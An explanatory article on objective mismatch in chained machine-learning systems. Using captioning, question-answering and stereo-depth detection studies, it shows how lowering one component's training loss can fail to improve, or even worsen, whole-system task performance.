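# Objective mismatch between component losses and task success in multi-component AI systems

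## What is each part of a multi-component AI system trained to do?

Many AI systems chain several models together, with each model's output serving as the next one's input. A voice assistant transcribes speech and then composes a reply to the transcript. A self-driving car may use one model to estimate distances and another to detect pedestrians from those distances. Engineers usually train each model separately to reduce its own errors, expecting better models to make a better system. This often works, but reducing a model's error does not always make the whole system more successful at its task. The gap between the error a model is trained to reduce and the system's success is called objective mismatch.

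### A photograph, a caption and an answer

A small multi-component system can answer questions about photographs using two models. A vision model writes a caption describing the photograph, and a language model uses the caption to answer the question. The language model never receives the photograph, so it cannot use any details the caption leaves out.

Each of the two models is a *component*, a part of the system with its own input and output. The *interface* is what one component passes to the next, here a few sentences of English. The captioner is *upstream*, meaning earlier in the chain, and the language model is *downstream*. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes the general case as a graph, with a point for every model and an arrow wherever one model's output feeds another. The arrows may branch and merge, but they never form a loop.

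By 2022 researchers were building question-answering systems with this structure, and *PromptCap* (Hu, Hua and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of how they fail. A photograph shows a city street with a traffic light and a McDonald's sign. Its human-written caption in a standard dataset reads "A traffic light on a pole on a city street." When asked what kind of food the restaurant on the sign serves, ChatGPT could not answer from that caption, which is accurate but does not mention the restaurant.

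Hu and colleagues then started from a general-purpose captioner and trained a new one that receives the question along with the photograph. The language model GPT-3 scored 74.1% on VQAv2, a collection of questions about photographs, with the new captioner's captions and 64.9% with the old one's. But when both captioners wrote general descriptions, they scored almost the same on CIDEr, a measure of overlap with human captions (150.1 for the new captioner, 147.9 for the old). Some of the gain on VQAv2 must come from giving the new captioner the question, which the old one never had. Still, a team that compared only their general captions would have had little reason to expect a nine-point difference on VQAv2.

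*CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measures how much useful information is lost when one model describes an image to another in words. It uses 33,027 multiple-choice questions about 657 images, and compares the answers models gave from the images with the answers a text-only model gave from the same models' captions. GPT-5 scored nearly 98% from the images, and the text-only model scored about nine points lower from GPT-5's captions. The loss was smallest for shopping pages (5 points) and largest for scenes of the kind a robot would meet (14 points). Part of the drop may be due to the text-only model, the older Qwen2.5 72B, rather than the captions. But the same model answered from every captioner's captions, so it does not explain the differences between captioners. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the much smaller LLaVA-OneVision-7B were 1.1 points apart when they answered from images, but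 17.2 points apart when the text-only model answered from their captions. A model's skill at answering questions about an image is evidently a poor guide to its skill at writing captions that another model can use.

### What the captioner's training rewards

A component's *local loss* is the error that its training reduces, measured on its own output. For a captioner, this is usually the negative log-likelihood of human-written captions. The model assigns a probability to each successive word of the human caption, and the loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of those probabilities, so it is low when the model gives the human wording a high probability.

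The annotators who wrote the captions and the instructions they followed therefore determine what the captioner learns. For the dataset behind the traffic-light caption, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015), in *Microsoft COCO Captions*, told paid annotators to describe all the important parts of a scene, leave out unimportant details, and not give people proper names. These rules are sensible for a general description, but they rest on the assumption that importance is a property of the scene, when for a system that answers questions it depends on the question.

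The *task outcome* is how well the whole system performs its intended task, measured on its final output or effect. In the example, it is the share of questions that the language model answers correctly, and no annotator had those questions in mind.

Training changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. A *gradient* describes how much and in which direction a loss changes as each parameter changes, and a training program uses it to adjust every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. When engineers train the captioner separately, its gradient comes from the caption loss alone. In *end-to-end training*, they compute a loss on the final answer, carry the gradient back through the language model into the captioner, and update both. They may also keep one component *frozen*, leaving its parameters unchanged, and pass the gradient through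 it to train the other.

### Two objectives side by side

Let the system have components numbered 1 to *K*. Component *k* computes a function $f_k$ with parameters $\theta_k$, and has its own labelled dataset $D_k$ of inputs $u$ and correct outputs $t$. Its local loss is $\ell_k$. Separate training solves, for each $k$,

$$\min_{\theta_k}\ \mathbb{E}_{(u,t)\sim D_k}\big[\,\ell_k\big(f_k(u;\theta_k),\,t\big)\,\big].$$

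In words, it looks for the parameters that make the component's average error on its own examples as small as possible. The designer of the system wants something else. Write $F$ for the composed system, $x$ for an input from the situations $D$ in which people will use it, and $R$ for a score of the final output. The designer's problem is

$$\max_{\theta_1,\dots,\theta_K}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\,R\big(x,\,F(x;\theta_1,\dots,\theta_K)\big)\,\big].$$

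For the photograph system, $x$ is a photograph with a question, and $R$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Optimas* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025) writes the objective in essentially this form for compound systems of language models and tools. It notes that individually well-optimised components may still work together poorly, because an upstream component has no information about which inputs suit the components after it.

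The first formula includes neither the score $R$ nor the other components, so the captioner's best parameters do not depend on which language model receives the captions or what people ask. The first formula also averages over a captioning dataset, while the second averages over examples from real use. Solving the first problem for every $k$ would solve the second only if each reduction in local loss also raised the whole system's score, and separate training does not guarantee that.

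A captioner can have a lower loss than another and still be less useful to the language model that reads its captions. Suppose that one in five people captioning a certain kind of street scene mentions the restaurant sign, and treat the mention as a single yes-or-no choice. A captioner that gives the mention probability $q$ has an expected loss of $-0.2\ln q - 0.8\ln(1-q)$. This loss is lowest at $q = 0.2$, where it is about 0.50. A second captioner with $q = 0.6$ has a loss of about 0.84. If each captioner outputs the version it rates more probable, the first always omits the sign and the second always includes it, so only the second enables the language model to answer a question about the restaurant. Training the first captioner on more captions of the same kind would not help, because its probability already matches how often annotators mention the sign.

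The one-in-five figure is invented, but people do mention some details less consistently than others. Chen and colleagues found that people captioning a photograph containing an elephant tend to mention the elephant, whereas they use adjectives such as "bright" inconsistently. A captioner that imitates people will share these habits, which cause a problem only when someone asks about a detail the caption omitted, such as how bright the room was.

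Better captions can still be useful. *Momentum-Coupled Rubric Adaptation for Detailed Image Captioning* (Ji, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares a base captioner with five others. On average, an AI judge preferred their captions to the base captioner's in 53% to 73% of comparisons. A fixed text-only model then answered questions using the captions. All five captioners raised its average score across five sets of questions, from 63.2 to between 64.9 and 67.2, and raised its score on questions about scanned documents by six to ten points. On TextVQA, which asks about writing in photographs, such as shop signs, four of the five scored 0.9 to 1.6 points below the base captioner, though differences that small may be partly due to chance. The pattern still fairly represents the ordinary case, in which a better component usually helps, but a good average can hide a type of question on which it does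 not.

### Passed-on errors and mismatched objectives

Objective mismatch is easy to confuse with error propagation, a more familiar weakness of chained models in which an upstream mistake spoils the final result. Suppose the captioner writes "bus" where the photograph shows a lorry, and the language model, asked what is blocking the road, answers that a bus is. Such errors can be serious, and in a long chain one early mistake may cause several later ones. But the designer can address them without a new objective, by continuing to reduce the captioner's local loss, because fewer upstream mistakes would always help.

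That remedy is unreliable when there is objective mismatch. One way to tell the two apart is to correct a component's output by hand and run the rest of the system on the correction. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) did this in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* with a captioning system that had three components. The first detected likely words in an image, the second composed 500 candidate captions from those words without access to the image, and the third picked the candidate that best matched the image. Paid workers repaired the output of one component at a time, and other workers judged the system's captions before and after each repair.

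For a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the word detector had wrongly listed "computer". Correcting the list made the caption worse, because the second component rated a teddy bear in glasses as improbable and wrote about a person instead. If errors simply propagated from one component to the next, correcting the list could not have made the caption worse. This is an example of *entanglement*, in which one component's usefulness depends on the particular behaviour and errors of another. Retraining the second component on corrected lists might have fixed this, but Nushi and colleagues did not do so. *Fixes That Fail*, by Wu, Guo and colleagues, defines a harder case, the self-defeating improvement, in which an upstream component gets better by its own measure and a downstream one gets worse even after retraining.

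### Why engineers train the parts separately

The obstacles to training directly on the designer's objective are mostly practical, and several apply to the photograph system.

The components learn from different kinds of data. A captioner learns from photographs paired with captions and a language model from large quantities of text, but examples that combine a photograph, a useful caption and a question are scarce. Hu and colleagues found no dataset of captions written to help with particular questions, so they had GPT-3 generate one from existing questions and answers. Different teams also often hold the data. Wu and colleagues note that two models' training data may be in different data centres, or that the models may run on incompatible software.

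A company may also buy one of the parts. Hu and colleagues could use GPT-3 only through a paid service that accepted and returned text but gave no access to the parameters. They could neither update the language model nor backpropagate gradients through it, so they could not train the two parts end to end.

Even with full access, gradients cannot pass through some parts of a system. Many companies use decision trees to select features from large sets. These trees split cases at sharp thresholds, so a small change in the input usually leaves the output unchanged but occasionally changes it abruptly. Written captions also block gradients, because a slight adjustment to the captioner either leaves a word unchanged or replaces it with another, with nothing in between.

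Components may also need retraining on different schedules. Wu and colleagues note that a service may update its personalisation models every few hours to follow its users' behaviour, while retraining a large language model that often would be impractical. New downstream models may also appear continually, in some services one for each new user. Hundreds or thousands of models can end up depending on one upstream model, and end-to-end training would require someone to decide how much weight to give each of them. A captioner that served a search engine, a shopping site and a reading aid for blind users would have to meet three sets of requirements, and a change that suited one could harm another. A local loss at least gives the captioner's team a target that stays the same when a customer changes something.

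Training components separately has advantages, and in large systems it is often the only feasible option. However, it does not test the assumption that connects component losses to task success.

### Where the term comes from

The term "objective mismatch" comes from model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a model that predicts the effects of actions, then uses those predictions to choose actions that earn reward. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) pointed out that the model is trained for accurate prediction while actions are chosen for reward, and that better prediction does not necessarily lead to better control. In a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, they deliberately searched for a harmful adjustment to a working model and found one that cut the reward from 176 to 98 while making the predictions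 slightly more accurate. This proves that a model can predict better and control worse, but not that ordinary training often produces such models.

*The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) extends the term "objective mismatch" to chatbots trained on human preferences. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), applies the idea to automated vehicles. Developers typically build the component that forecasts movements independently of the one that controls the vehicle, and components that pass their own tests may still fail when combined.

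## Can improving one part make the whole system worse?

Improving one part can make the whole system worse, although most improvements help. Nushi and colleagues measured both effects when they repaired the components of the three-part captioning system by hand. People often cite the experiment only for the harm.

### A captioner in three parts

*From Captions to Visual Concepts and Back* (2014) describes the three-component system, which Fang, Deng and colleagues built at Microsoft Research. The detector checks a photograph for the 1,000 most common words in human captions and gives each word it finds a score between 0 and 1. The language model then searches for probable sentences that use as many of those words as possible, and the reranker picks one of the model's 500 best.

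Fang and colleagues trained the language model on human captions, each paired with the words the detector had found in the photograph. Those word lists contained mistakes, so the language model learned to write from imperfect information. It could also make up for some of the mistakes because it had learned which words tend to occur together. The reranker was instead trained to improve BLEU scores, which measure how many short word sequences a caption shares with human-written captions.

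There was already a small objective mismatch at this stage. Fang and colleagues tried adding more features to the language model, which considerably lowered its perplexity (perplexity falls as a model gives human captions a higher probability). But the captions did not score better on BLEU, and people did not prefer them.

### Correcting one component at a time

Nushi and colleagues wanted to know which component was worth improving before anyone spent months on it. They paid crowdworkers to do what a better component would do on 1,000 photographs. For the detector, workers looked at each photograph and its word list, then added or removed objects and activities. The other two components then ran as usual on the corrected list.

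Workers repaired the other two components in the same way. For the language model, they removed sentences that were badly written or described something unlikely. Like the model, they could not see the photograph. For the reranker, workers saw the photograph with the top ten captions and chose up to three, and the most popular choice became the system's caption. Crowdworkers then rated the new captions from 1 to 5, and a caption counted as satisfactory if most of its raters gave it a 4 or a 5. Repairing all three components in turn and rating the results cost $1,850.

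| Repair | Satisfactory captions | Accuracy (1–5) | Fluency (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 3.67 | 4.51 |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% | 4.05 | 4.51 |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% | 3.68 | 4.43 |
| Detector, all repairs | 68.0% | 4.04 | 4.43 |
| Language model | 59.3% | 3.71 | 4.63 |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 4.15 | 4.63 |
| All three components | 86.9% | 4.45 | 4.66 |

The system's designers had expected the detector to matter more than the reranker, but repairing the reranker helped more. The comparison favours the reranker, though, because people repaired it by choosing the captions they thought fitted best, and people then judged the results. The repair therefore came close to optimising the outcome directly. The comparison puts the language model at a disadvantage, because workers could delete its bad sentences but not write better ones. The gain of 1.5 points is therefore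 a poor guide to what a better language model would have achieved.

Correcting activities was the only fix that lowered the share of satisfactory captions. The drop was seven captions in 1,000, which could easily be chance, but other results suggest it may be real. Captions written from corrected activities were very slightly more accurate and more detailed, but they were less fluent and described plausible situations less often. Correcting objects and activities together was also slightly worse than correcting objects alone. Nushi and colleagues traced the problem to the language model, which sometimes could not build a sensible sentence around a correct verb and produced captions such as "A woman holding an office".

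They call this *non-monotonic error*, meaning that improving a part does not always improve the whole. Most repairs in their experiment helped on average, but the effect appeared in one type of repair and in particular photographs. The harm occurred mainly in photographs whose original captions were already satisfactory, since these captions had little room to improve but could still get worse.

### The teddy bear in glasses

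The teddy bear photograph shows how a correction can do harm. The detector gave its highest score, 0.92, to "teddy" and its lowest, 0.63, to "glasses". The words "bear", "wearing", "keyboard" and the mistaken "computer" all scored above 0.8. The system used this list to write "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer", which is wrong about the computer but right about the main subject.

The corrected list left out "computer" and gave every remaining word a score of 1.0. The system's new caption described a person in glasses holding the teddy bear on top of a keyboard, because the language model assigned a low probability to a bear in glasses.

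Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021), in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, suggest that the changed scores brought the person into the caption by putting more emphasis on "glasses", though they say a causal explanation is hard to give. If they are right, removing "computer" may have contributed little to the person's appearance. Deleting that word while keeping the other scores the same would have separated the effects of the two changes.

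On this reading, two mistakes had been cancelling each other out. The detector gave the glasses too low a score, although they really were there, and this let the language model leave them out. The language model was also poor at predicting what a teddy bear might wear, but the low score hid this weakness until the detector's output was corrected.

The language model's training may have made matters worse. The workers judged that more than half the objects on the detector's lists did not belong there, so a model trained on such lists may have learned to treat low-scoring objects as likely errors. Few of its training lists would have contained only words that were certain. Retraining it on corrected lists could teach it to handle certainty, but it might still not learn that bears can wear glasses, because few captions mention bears wearing them.

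### How far the result carries

The system is old, with a language model that relied on sequences of at most four words and a vocabulary too small to include the word "guitar". Current vision-language models describe a photograph directly and should be able to describe a bear in glasses with little difficulty. But engineers still chain specialised models together, partly to save money. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) reports three such systems that performed about as well as single large models, at up to 71% lower cost.

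Failures between components still occur. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) analysed 150 incident reports from recent systems and found cases in which individually correct parts behaved wrongly together. However, incident reports cover only failures, so we cannot use them to estimate how often improving one part does harm.

Hand-made repairs are limited because they simulate a nearly perfect component, whereas a real upgrade removes some errors and usually introduces new ones. They also leave the other components unchanged, while a team that installed a better detector would probably adjust the rest of the system to it. Tran, He and colleagues (2016), in *Rich Image Captioning in the Wild*, did roughly that when they built a successor to the Microsoft captioner with a much stronger vision model and retuned other parts. On 1,000 photographs, the share of captions that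 people rated excellent rose from 40.6% to 51.4%. Tran and colleagues credit mainly the vision model, but because they changed several things at once, their result does not show how the new model would have performed in the old system.

An earlier experiment is more troubling because it included retraining. In *Human-Machine CRFs for Identifying Bottlenecks in Holistic Scene Understanding*, Mottaghi, Fidler and colleagues (2014) studied a system that assigns each part of a photograph to a category such as grass, cow or car. The system combines several sources of evidence, including one component's labels for small regions and another's for larger ones. The researchers replaced one component at a time with people, then retrained the model that combines the evidence.

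People labelled the small regions less accurately than the machine did (72.2% against 77.4%), because they saw each region cut out of its surroundings. Yet the whole system's accuracy rose from 77.2% to 82.3% when it used their labels. People labelled the larger regions more accurately than the machine did (84.3% against 79.6%), but when the system used those labels as well, its accuracy fell to 78.9%.

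The explanation seems to be that people and the machine made different kinds of mistakes. The machine looked at a wide area around each region and confused things that occur side by side, such as birds and grass, while people confused things that look alike, such as cars and boats. When people labelled one level and the machine labelled the other, each could correct the other's mistakes. That advantage was lost when people labelled both levels. Mottaghi and colleagues tested the idea without people by adding a second machine classifier that looked at a much smaller area, and the system's accuracy rose by 2.4 points.

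### "Changing Anything Changes Everything"

A year later, *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, gave a general warning that fits this result. Improving one model in a system that combines several can lower the system's accuracy if the improved model's remaining errors are more like those of the other models. The paper is better known for the phrase "Changing Anything Changes Everything", which first described the inputs of a single model. If the values of one input shift, retraining may change the weight the model gives to every other input. Sculley and colleagues extended the phrase to training settings, the choice of data and practically every other adjustment.

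Sculley and colleagues warn that silently correcting a badly calibrated signal can make a downstream model perform worse if it has adapted to the error. In an invented example, a car's distance estimator reads 10% short, and the braking component, trained on its estimates, has learned to brake when the estimate falls to 18 metres. The car then brakes at a true distance of 20 metres, as it should. If the estimator's team corrects the error without telling anyone, the car will brake at 18 metres, two metres late. Sculley and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the old signal until engineers have checked the new one, though the copy may go out of date in the meantime.

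A harder case arises when a team fixes a model's errors by training a second, small model to correct its output, and later a third to correct the second. Each correcting model depends on the particular errors of the one before it, so making any single model more accurate can make the whole system worse. Sculley and colleagues call this an "improvement deadlock".

Retraining the braking component would solve the problem in the car, but Wu and colleagues showed that retraining does not always fix self-defeating improvements.

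Sculley and colleagues argue from experience and offer no measurements. Amershi, Begel and colleagues (2019), in *Software Engineering for Machine Learning*, interviewed 14 people at Microsoft and surveyed 551 more. They give much the same explanation for non-monotonic error, that the rest of the system has not been tuned to the latest improvement. This adds only limited support, because two of them, Nushi and Kamar, had also run the captioning experiment, and the survey did not measure how often the problem occurs.

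### No standard of correctness

Programmers routinely fix bugs in ordinary software without expecting the program to get worse, even though its parts also depend on one another. Kästner and colleagues think learned components differ because they lack a *specification*, a description that determines whether an output is correct for a given input.

They compare the captioner with a program that prepares tax returns. One part calculates taxable income, another calculates deductions, and a third writes the return. Each part's output is either right or wrong for its input. If all three are right, so is the return, and if the return is wrong, an engineer can check the parts in turn to find the faulty one. Correcting one part may expose a bug that already existed in another.

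Engineers cannot check the captioner this way. For one photograph it produced "A blender sitting on top of a cake", though there was no blender. The detector had wrongly identified a blender, with only moderate confidence (a score of 0.57). The language model had built an odd sentence from the words it received and ranked it 108th of 500. The reranker had then chosen that sentence despite its low rank. Each component did somewhat badly, and no rule determines which of them should have prevented the error. Engineers used machine learning here because nobody could write down what makes a caption correct. They can measure each component's average performance, but they cannot tell from good averages how the components will behave together on a particular photograph.

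Ordinary software differs from AI systems only in degree, as Kästner and colleagues acknowledge. Most programs have only informal specifications, and separately tested parts sometimes clash. They describe two add-ons for a blogging program. One replaces a code in square brackets with the weather, and the other turns typed smileys into pictures. The weather code happens to end in the characters for a smiley, so the smiley add-on can break the code before the weather add-on reads it.

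A specification for each component's output might not have prevented the bad teddy-bear caption either. The corrected word list was right by any ordinary standard, but nobody had guaranteed that the language model would write a sensible caption from every correct list. The argument therefore explains why improving one component cannot guarantee a better system, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how often such an improvement will make the system worse.

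The same difficulty affects systems built from language models. In *Specifications*, Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024) distinguish a description of what a task should achieve from a way to verify that an output achieves it, and argue that instructions in everyday language often supply neither clearly. Developers can require a fixed output format, but that mostly governs form. A program that checks the format would accept a caption that left out the restaurant sign, as long as no field was missing. To catch the omission, developers have to check the answers the captions lead to, and they can also use those answers to train the captioner.

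Engineers can sometimes write down part of a specification. *SETA* (2026) describes a method that uses rules about how outputs should respond to a small change in the input. For example, darkening a photograph slightly should not change its caption. The method changes many inputs, records which components break the rules, and estimates how much each component contributed to the system's failures. It can miss errors that no rule covers, and a broken rule may not be the cause of a failure. Finding a faulty component also doesn't show that repairing it will help. The detector was clearly wrong about the teddy bear's computer, but correcting its list still made the caption worse.

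## Why does a lower error in one part not always help the task?

When an upgrade to one component makes a system worse, retraining the components after it does not always fully repair the damage. The captioning study did not include retraining, but Wu and colleagues tried it in a system that detects cars and pedestrians, and some of the harm remained. They also explain what causes such harm.

An upgrade is a *self-defeating improvement* if it lowers a component's error on a fixed test of that component's task, but at least one downstream component does worse on a fixed test of its own task, even after engineers retrain it by the same method on the new outputs.

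### Where an improvement can get lost

Suppose a chain of clinics must keep its vaccines between 2°C and 8°C. An upstream model estimates each fridge's temperature from its electricity use, and a downstream model uses the estimate to decide whether to sound an alarm. The upstream model wrongly reports 12°C when a fridge freezes to −1°C. The alarm still works because a single cut-off at 8°C catches both overheated and frozen fridges.

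Now suppose a new upstream model outputs 5°C for the frozen fridge. Its error has fallen from 13 degrees to 6, but it now gives the frozen fridge the same reading as a healthy one, so no downstream model could tell them apart. Wu and colleagues call this kind of loss *upstream error*.

A better upgrade would correctly report −1°C. But if the downstream model can learn only one cut-off, it can no longer catch both the frozen and the overheated fridges without also sounding the alarm for healthy ones. This is *downstream approximation error*, in which the estimates contain the necessary information but the downstream model is too simple to use it.

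Given enough examples, a downstream model that could learn two cut-offs would solve that problem. But if its training data included only three frozen fridges, it might put the lower cut-off in the wrong place. This is *downstream estimation error*, and it can rise because the new estimates require two cut-offs instead of one.

These three errors add up to all the avoidable error in the downstream task. Let $v$ be the upstream model, $w$ the downstream model trained on its outputs, and $L(w,v)$ the expected loss on the downstream task. Let $L^{*}$ be the lowest loss that any method could reach from the original data. Let $L_{\text{any}}(v)$ be the lowest that any downstream model could reach from the outputs of $v$, and $L_{\text{allowed}}(v)$ the lowest for the type of downstream model the engineers use, such as a single cut-off. Then

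$$L(w,v)-L^{*}=\underbrace{L_{\text{any}}(v)-L^{*}}_{\text{upstream error}}+\underbrace{L_{\text{allowed}}(v)-L_{\text{any}}(v)}_{\text{approximation error}}+\underbrace{L(w,v)-L_{\text{allowed}}(v)}_{\text{estimation error}}.$$

The middle quantities cancel, so the equation always holds, and an upgrade that raises the total must have raised at least one of the three terms. Engineers can reduce upstream error by changing what the upstream model learns, approximation error by using a more flexible downstream model, and estimation error by collecting more data. However, they cannot calculate the terms for a real system, because nobody knows what the best possible model would achieve, so they have to run experiments to work out which term has grown.

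### The wrong mistakes and the wrong cases

Wu and colleagues give two reasons why upstream error can rise while the upstream model improves. One is *loss mismatch*, in which the upstream test penalises mistakes that do not matter downstream or does not penalise mistakes that do. The fridge model's test measured error in degrees, so reporting 5°C for a frozen fridge scored much better than reporting 12°C, but the alarm depended only on whether the estimate fell inside the safe range.

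The other is *distribution mismatch*, in which the test may penalise the right mistakes but gives too much weight to cases that are rare in the downstream task. Suppose an image model learns to separate cats from dogs, and a downstream model uses its internal features to identify dog breeds. The image model could get better at its own task by representing all dogs in nearly the same way, which would leave the breed model with little information for telling breeds apart. Wu and colleagues cite a similar result from Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2019), who found that some techniques for preventing overfitting made networks more accurate on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, but less useful for other recognition tasks.

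A component's average accuracy can also improve while it gets worse on particular cases. *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) warns that updating a cloud service for image recognition can introduce new errors into the systems that call it. Teams that compare only the two versions' average accuracy would not notice these errors.

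### Two upstream models whose mistakes cancel

When a downstream model depends on several upstream models, the value of each upstream model can depend on the mistakes of the others. Suppose a car needs to know the distance to a cyclist 30 metres away, past a zebra crossing. One model estimates the distance from the car to the crossing (really 20 metres), and another estimates the distance from the crossing to the cyclist (really 10). Both place the crossing two metres too far from the car, so they report 22 and 8 metres, which add up to the correct 30. Correcting only one of the models would make the total wrong by two metres.

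If engineers eliminate the first model's error, the total becomes 28. Retraining the component that adds the distances would help if the second model were always two metres short, but not if its error varied unpredictably from one image to the next, because the first model's matching error would no longer cancel it.

Wu and colleagues call the resulting loss *upstream compatibility error*, the part of the upstream error that arises because one upstream model is not the best match for the other. Upgrading one model can change which model would match it best, so the other may become a worse match even if it hasn't changed.

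Compatibility can also suffer when an upgrade makes two models too similar. For example, two models might each try to pick out the pedestrians among 50 pedestrians and 50 posts. One flags every pedestrian and 10 posts, so it is 90% accurate. The other flags every pedestrian and 20 different posts, so it is 80% accurate. A downstream model that requires both flags makes no mistakes. If engineers replace the weaker model with one that is 90% accurate but flags the same 10 posts as its partner, the system's accuracy falls from 100% to 90%. Retraining the downstream model cannot help, because the two models now provide identical information. Mottaghi and colleagues may have seen a milder version of this effect when people labelled both the small and the large regions of a photograph.

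Wu and colleagues admit that their examples of compatibility error may seem contrived. They suggest it could arise in advertising, where one model predicts whether a person will click on an advertisement and another predicts whether the person will buy the product. A person can buy only after clicking, so the two models' predictions are likely to be related. They did not test this, and their main experiment has only one trained upstream model, so it provides no evidence about how often compatibility error occurs.

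### One pixel at ten metres and at forty

The experiment concerns a car that judges distance with two cameras mounted side by side. An object appears in a slightly different position in each camera's image, and the shift between the two positions, measured in pixels, is its *disparity*. Nearby objects shift more than distant ones:

$$\text{depth}=\frac{C}{\text{disparity}}.$$

The constant $C$ is the cameras' focal length multiplied by the distance between them. *Pseudo-LiDAR++* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives a typical focal length of 721 pixels and a typical distance of 0.54 metres for KITTI, a widely used collection of driving recordings. $C$ is therefore about 389, and rounding it to 400 keeps the arithmetic simple.

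If depth in metres is 400 divided by disparity in pixels, an object 10 metres away has a disparity of 40 pixels. If a model estimates 39, the calculated depth is 10.26 metres, which is 26 centimetres too far. An object 40 metres away has a disparity of 10 pixels. If the model estimates 9, the calculated depth is 44.4 metres, which is 4.4 metres too far. The same one-pixel error therefore causes a depth error about 17 times as large for the farther object.

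For small errors, the depth error is roughly the disparity error multiplied by the square of the depth and divided by $C$. The same disparity error therefore produces about 16 times as much depth error at 40 metres as at 10 metres. Training on disparity error penalises both cases equally, while training on depth error gives distant objects far more weight.

The choice of loss matters because some error always remains, and the loss affects where that error occurs. If the model could get every disparity right, both losses would be zero and the choice would make no difference.

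### Why the car and pedestrian detectors got worse

Wu and colleagues trained two versions of the same disparity network, an old one to minimise depth error and a new one to minimise disparity error. The new version had a lower average disparity error, at 1.21 pixels against 1.28. All of the gain came from objects within 20 metres, where the error fell from 1.32 to 1.21. Beyond 20 metres, it rose from about 1.1 to 1.2.

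A fixed program turned the disparities into a 3D point cloud, and a detector searched the cloud for cars or pedestrians. The researchers trained two detector designs, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet, separately on the outputs of each disparity model. They scored the detectors by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the real objects and raises fewer false alarms. They also trained and tested the detectors on the true disparities, to measure how well detection would work with a perfect disparity model.

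| Task and detector | Old disparity model | New disparity model | True disparities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 | 55.46 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 | 62.16 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN trained on nearby ones only | 30.53 | 34.20 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet trained on nearby ones only | 44.10 | 46.14 | 62.16 |

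Both car detectors got slightly worse with the new model. Most cars in the recordings are fairly far away, where the new model's disparities were less accurate and each pixel of disparity error causes a larger error in estimated depth. The new model reduced errors that mattered little for finding cars, so Wu and colleagues attribute the detectors' decline to a rise in upstream error.

Chance could partly explain the drops of about one point, because Wu and colleagues do not report how much the scores vary between training runs. But an earlier result supports their explanation. Yurong You and colleagues had made the opposite change to the same network, replacing disparity error with depth error, and Point-RCNN's score for moderately difficult cars rose from 44.9 to 46.8. In effect, Wu and colleagues undid a change already known to help and judged the result by a measure that made it look like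 progress. The experiment therefore shows that self-defeating improvements can happen in a realistic system, but not that ordinary upgrades often cause them.

The pedestrian result needs another explanation. Point-RCNN's score fell by almost seven points, although the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new disparities were more accurate. But the detector had trained on pedestrians at every distance. Wu and colleagues suspected that the distant ones now appeared as noisier point clouds, which made it harder for the detector to learn a pedestrian's shape.

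They checked this by removing from the training data all pedestrians more than 20 metres away. Point-RCNN then scored 34.20 with the new disparity model and 30.53 with the old one, so the upgrade now helped. The new disparities must have contained useful information about nearby pedestrians that the detector had failed to use before. That points to approximation or estimation error, though the experiment does not distinguish between them. The detector's training had also covered distances that its test ignored, which was a second mismatch.

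Restricting the training data to nearby pedestrians did not make the new disparity model a real improvement for Point-RCNN. The detector scored 34.20, just below the 34.42 it had scored with the old model and all the training data, and a detector trained without distant pedestrians may not recognise them. Frustum PointNet's score hardly changed with the new model, although it fell from 50.49 to 48.29 on a second measure that compares positions as seen from above. When trained only on nearby pedestrians, it reached 46.14 on the first measure, its best result with either disparity model. The harm to pedestrian detection therefore depended heavily on which detector used the disparities.

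Accurate disparities still help considerably. When the detectors used all the training data, they scored 19 to 28 points higher with true disparities than with those from the old model. An upgrade that reduced errors at every distance would probably have helped both tasks. The upgrade in the experiment reduced some errors and increased others, and the average error could not show whether the overall effect was beneficial. The effect could also differ between the two detectors, since they may have conflicting requirements.

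### Direction and sensitivity

The same reasoning applies to any component whose output can be slightly wrong. Write $e$ for the error in the output, as a list of numbers, and $g$ for the gradient of the task score with respect to that output. Each number in $g$ is the rate at which the score changes as one part of the output changes. For small errors, the change in the score is approximately

$$\Delta R\approx g\cdot e=\sum_i g_i e_i.$$

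The effect on the task therefore depends on the direction of the error and on how sensitive the task is to errors in that direction. A typical local loss is the average of $\lVert e\rVert^2=\sum_i e_i^2$, which ignores the sign of each error and does not include $g$.

Suppose a driving score falls by five points for each metre that a model misplaces a cyclist away from the car's path, but does not change if the model misplaces the cyclist along the road. A three-metre error along the road has a squared error of 9, while a one-metre error away from the path has a squared error of 1. Replacing the first error with the second would therefore reduce the model's squared error from 9 to 1 but lower the driving score by five points.

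The formula is an approximation for small errors and for scores that change smoothly. Leaving a restaurant sign out of a caption is not a small error in this sense. When the correct output already gives the highest possible score, $g$ is zero, and the harm depends on how steeply the score falls as the output moves away from the correct one. That steepness can also vary with the direction of the error and from case to case.

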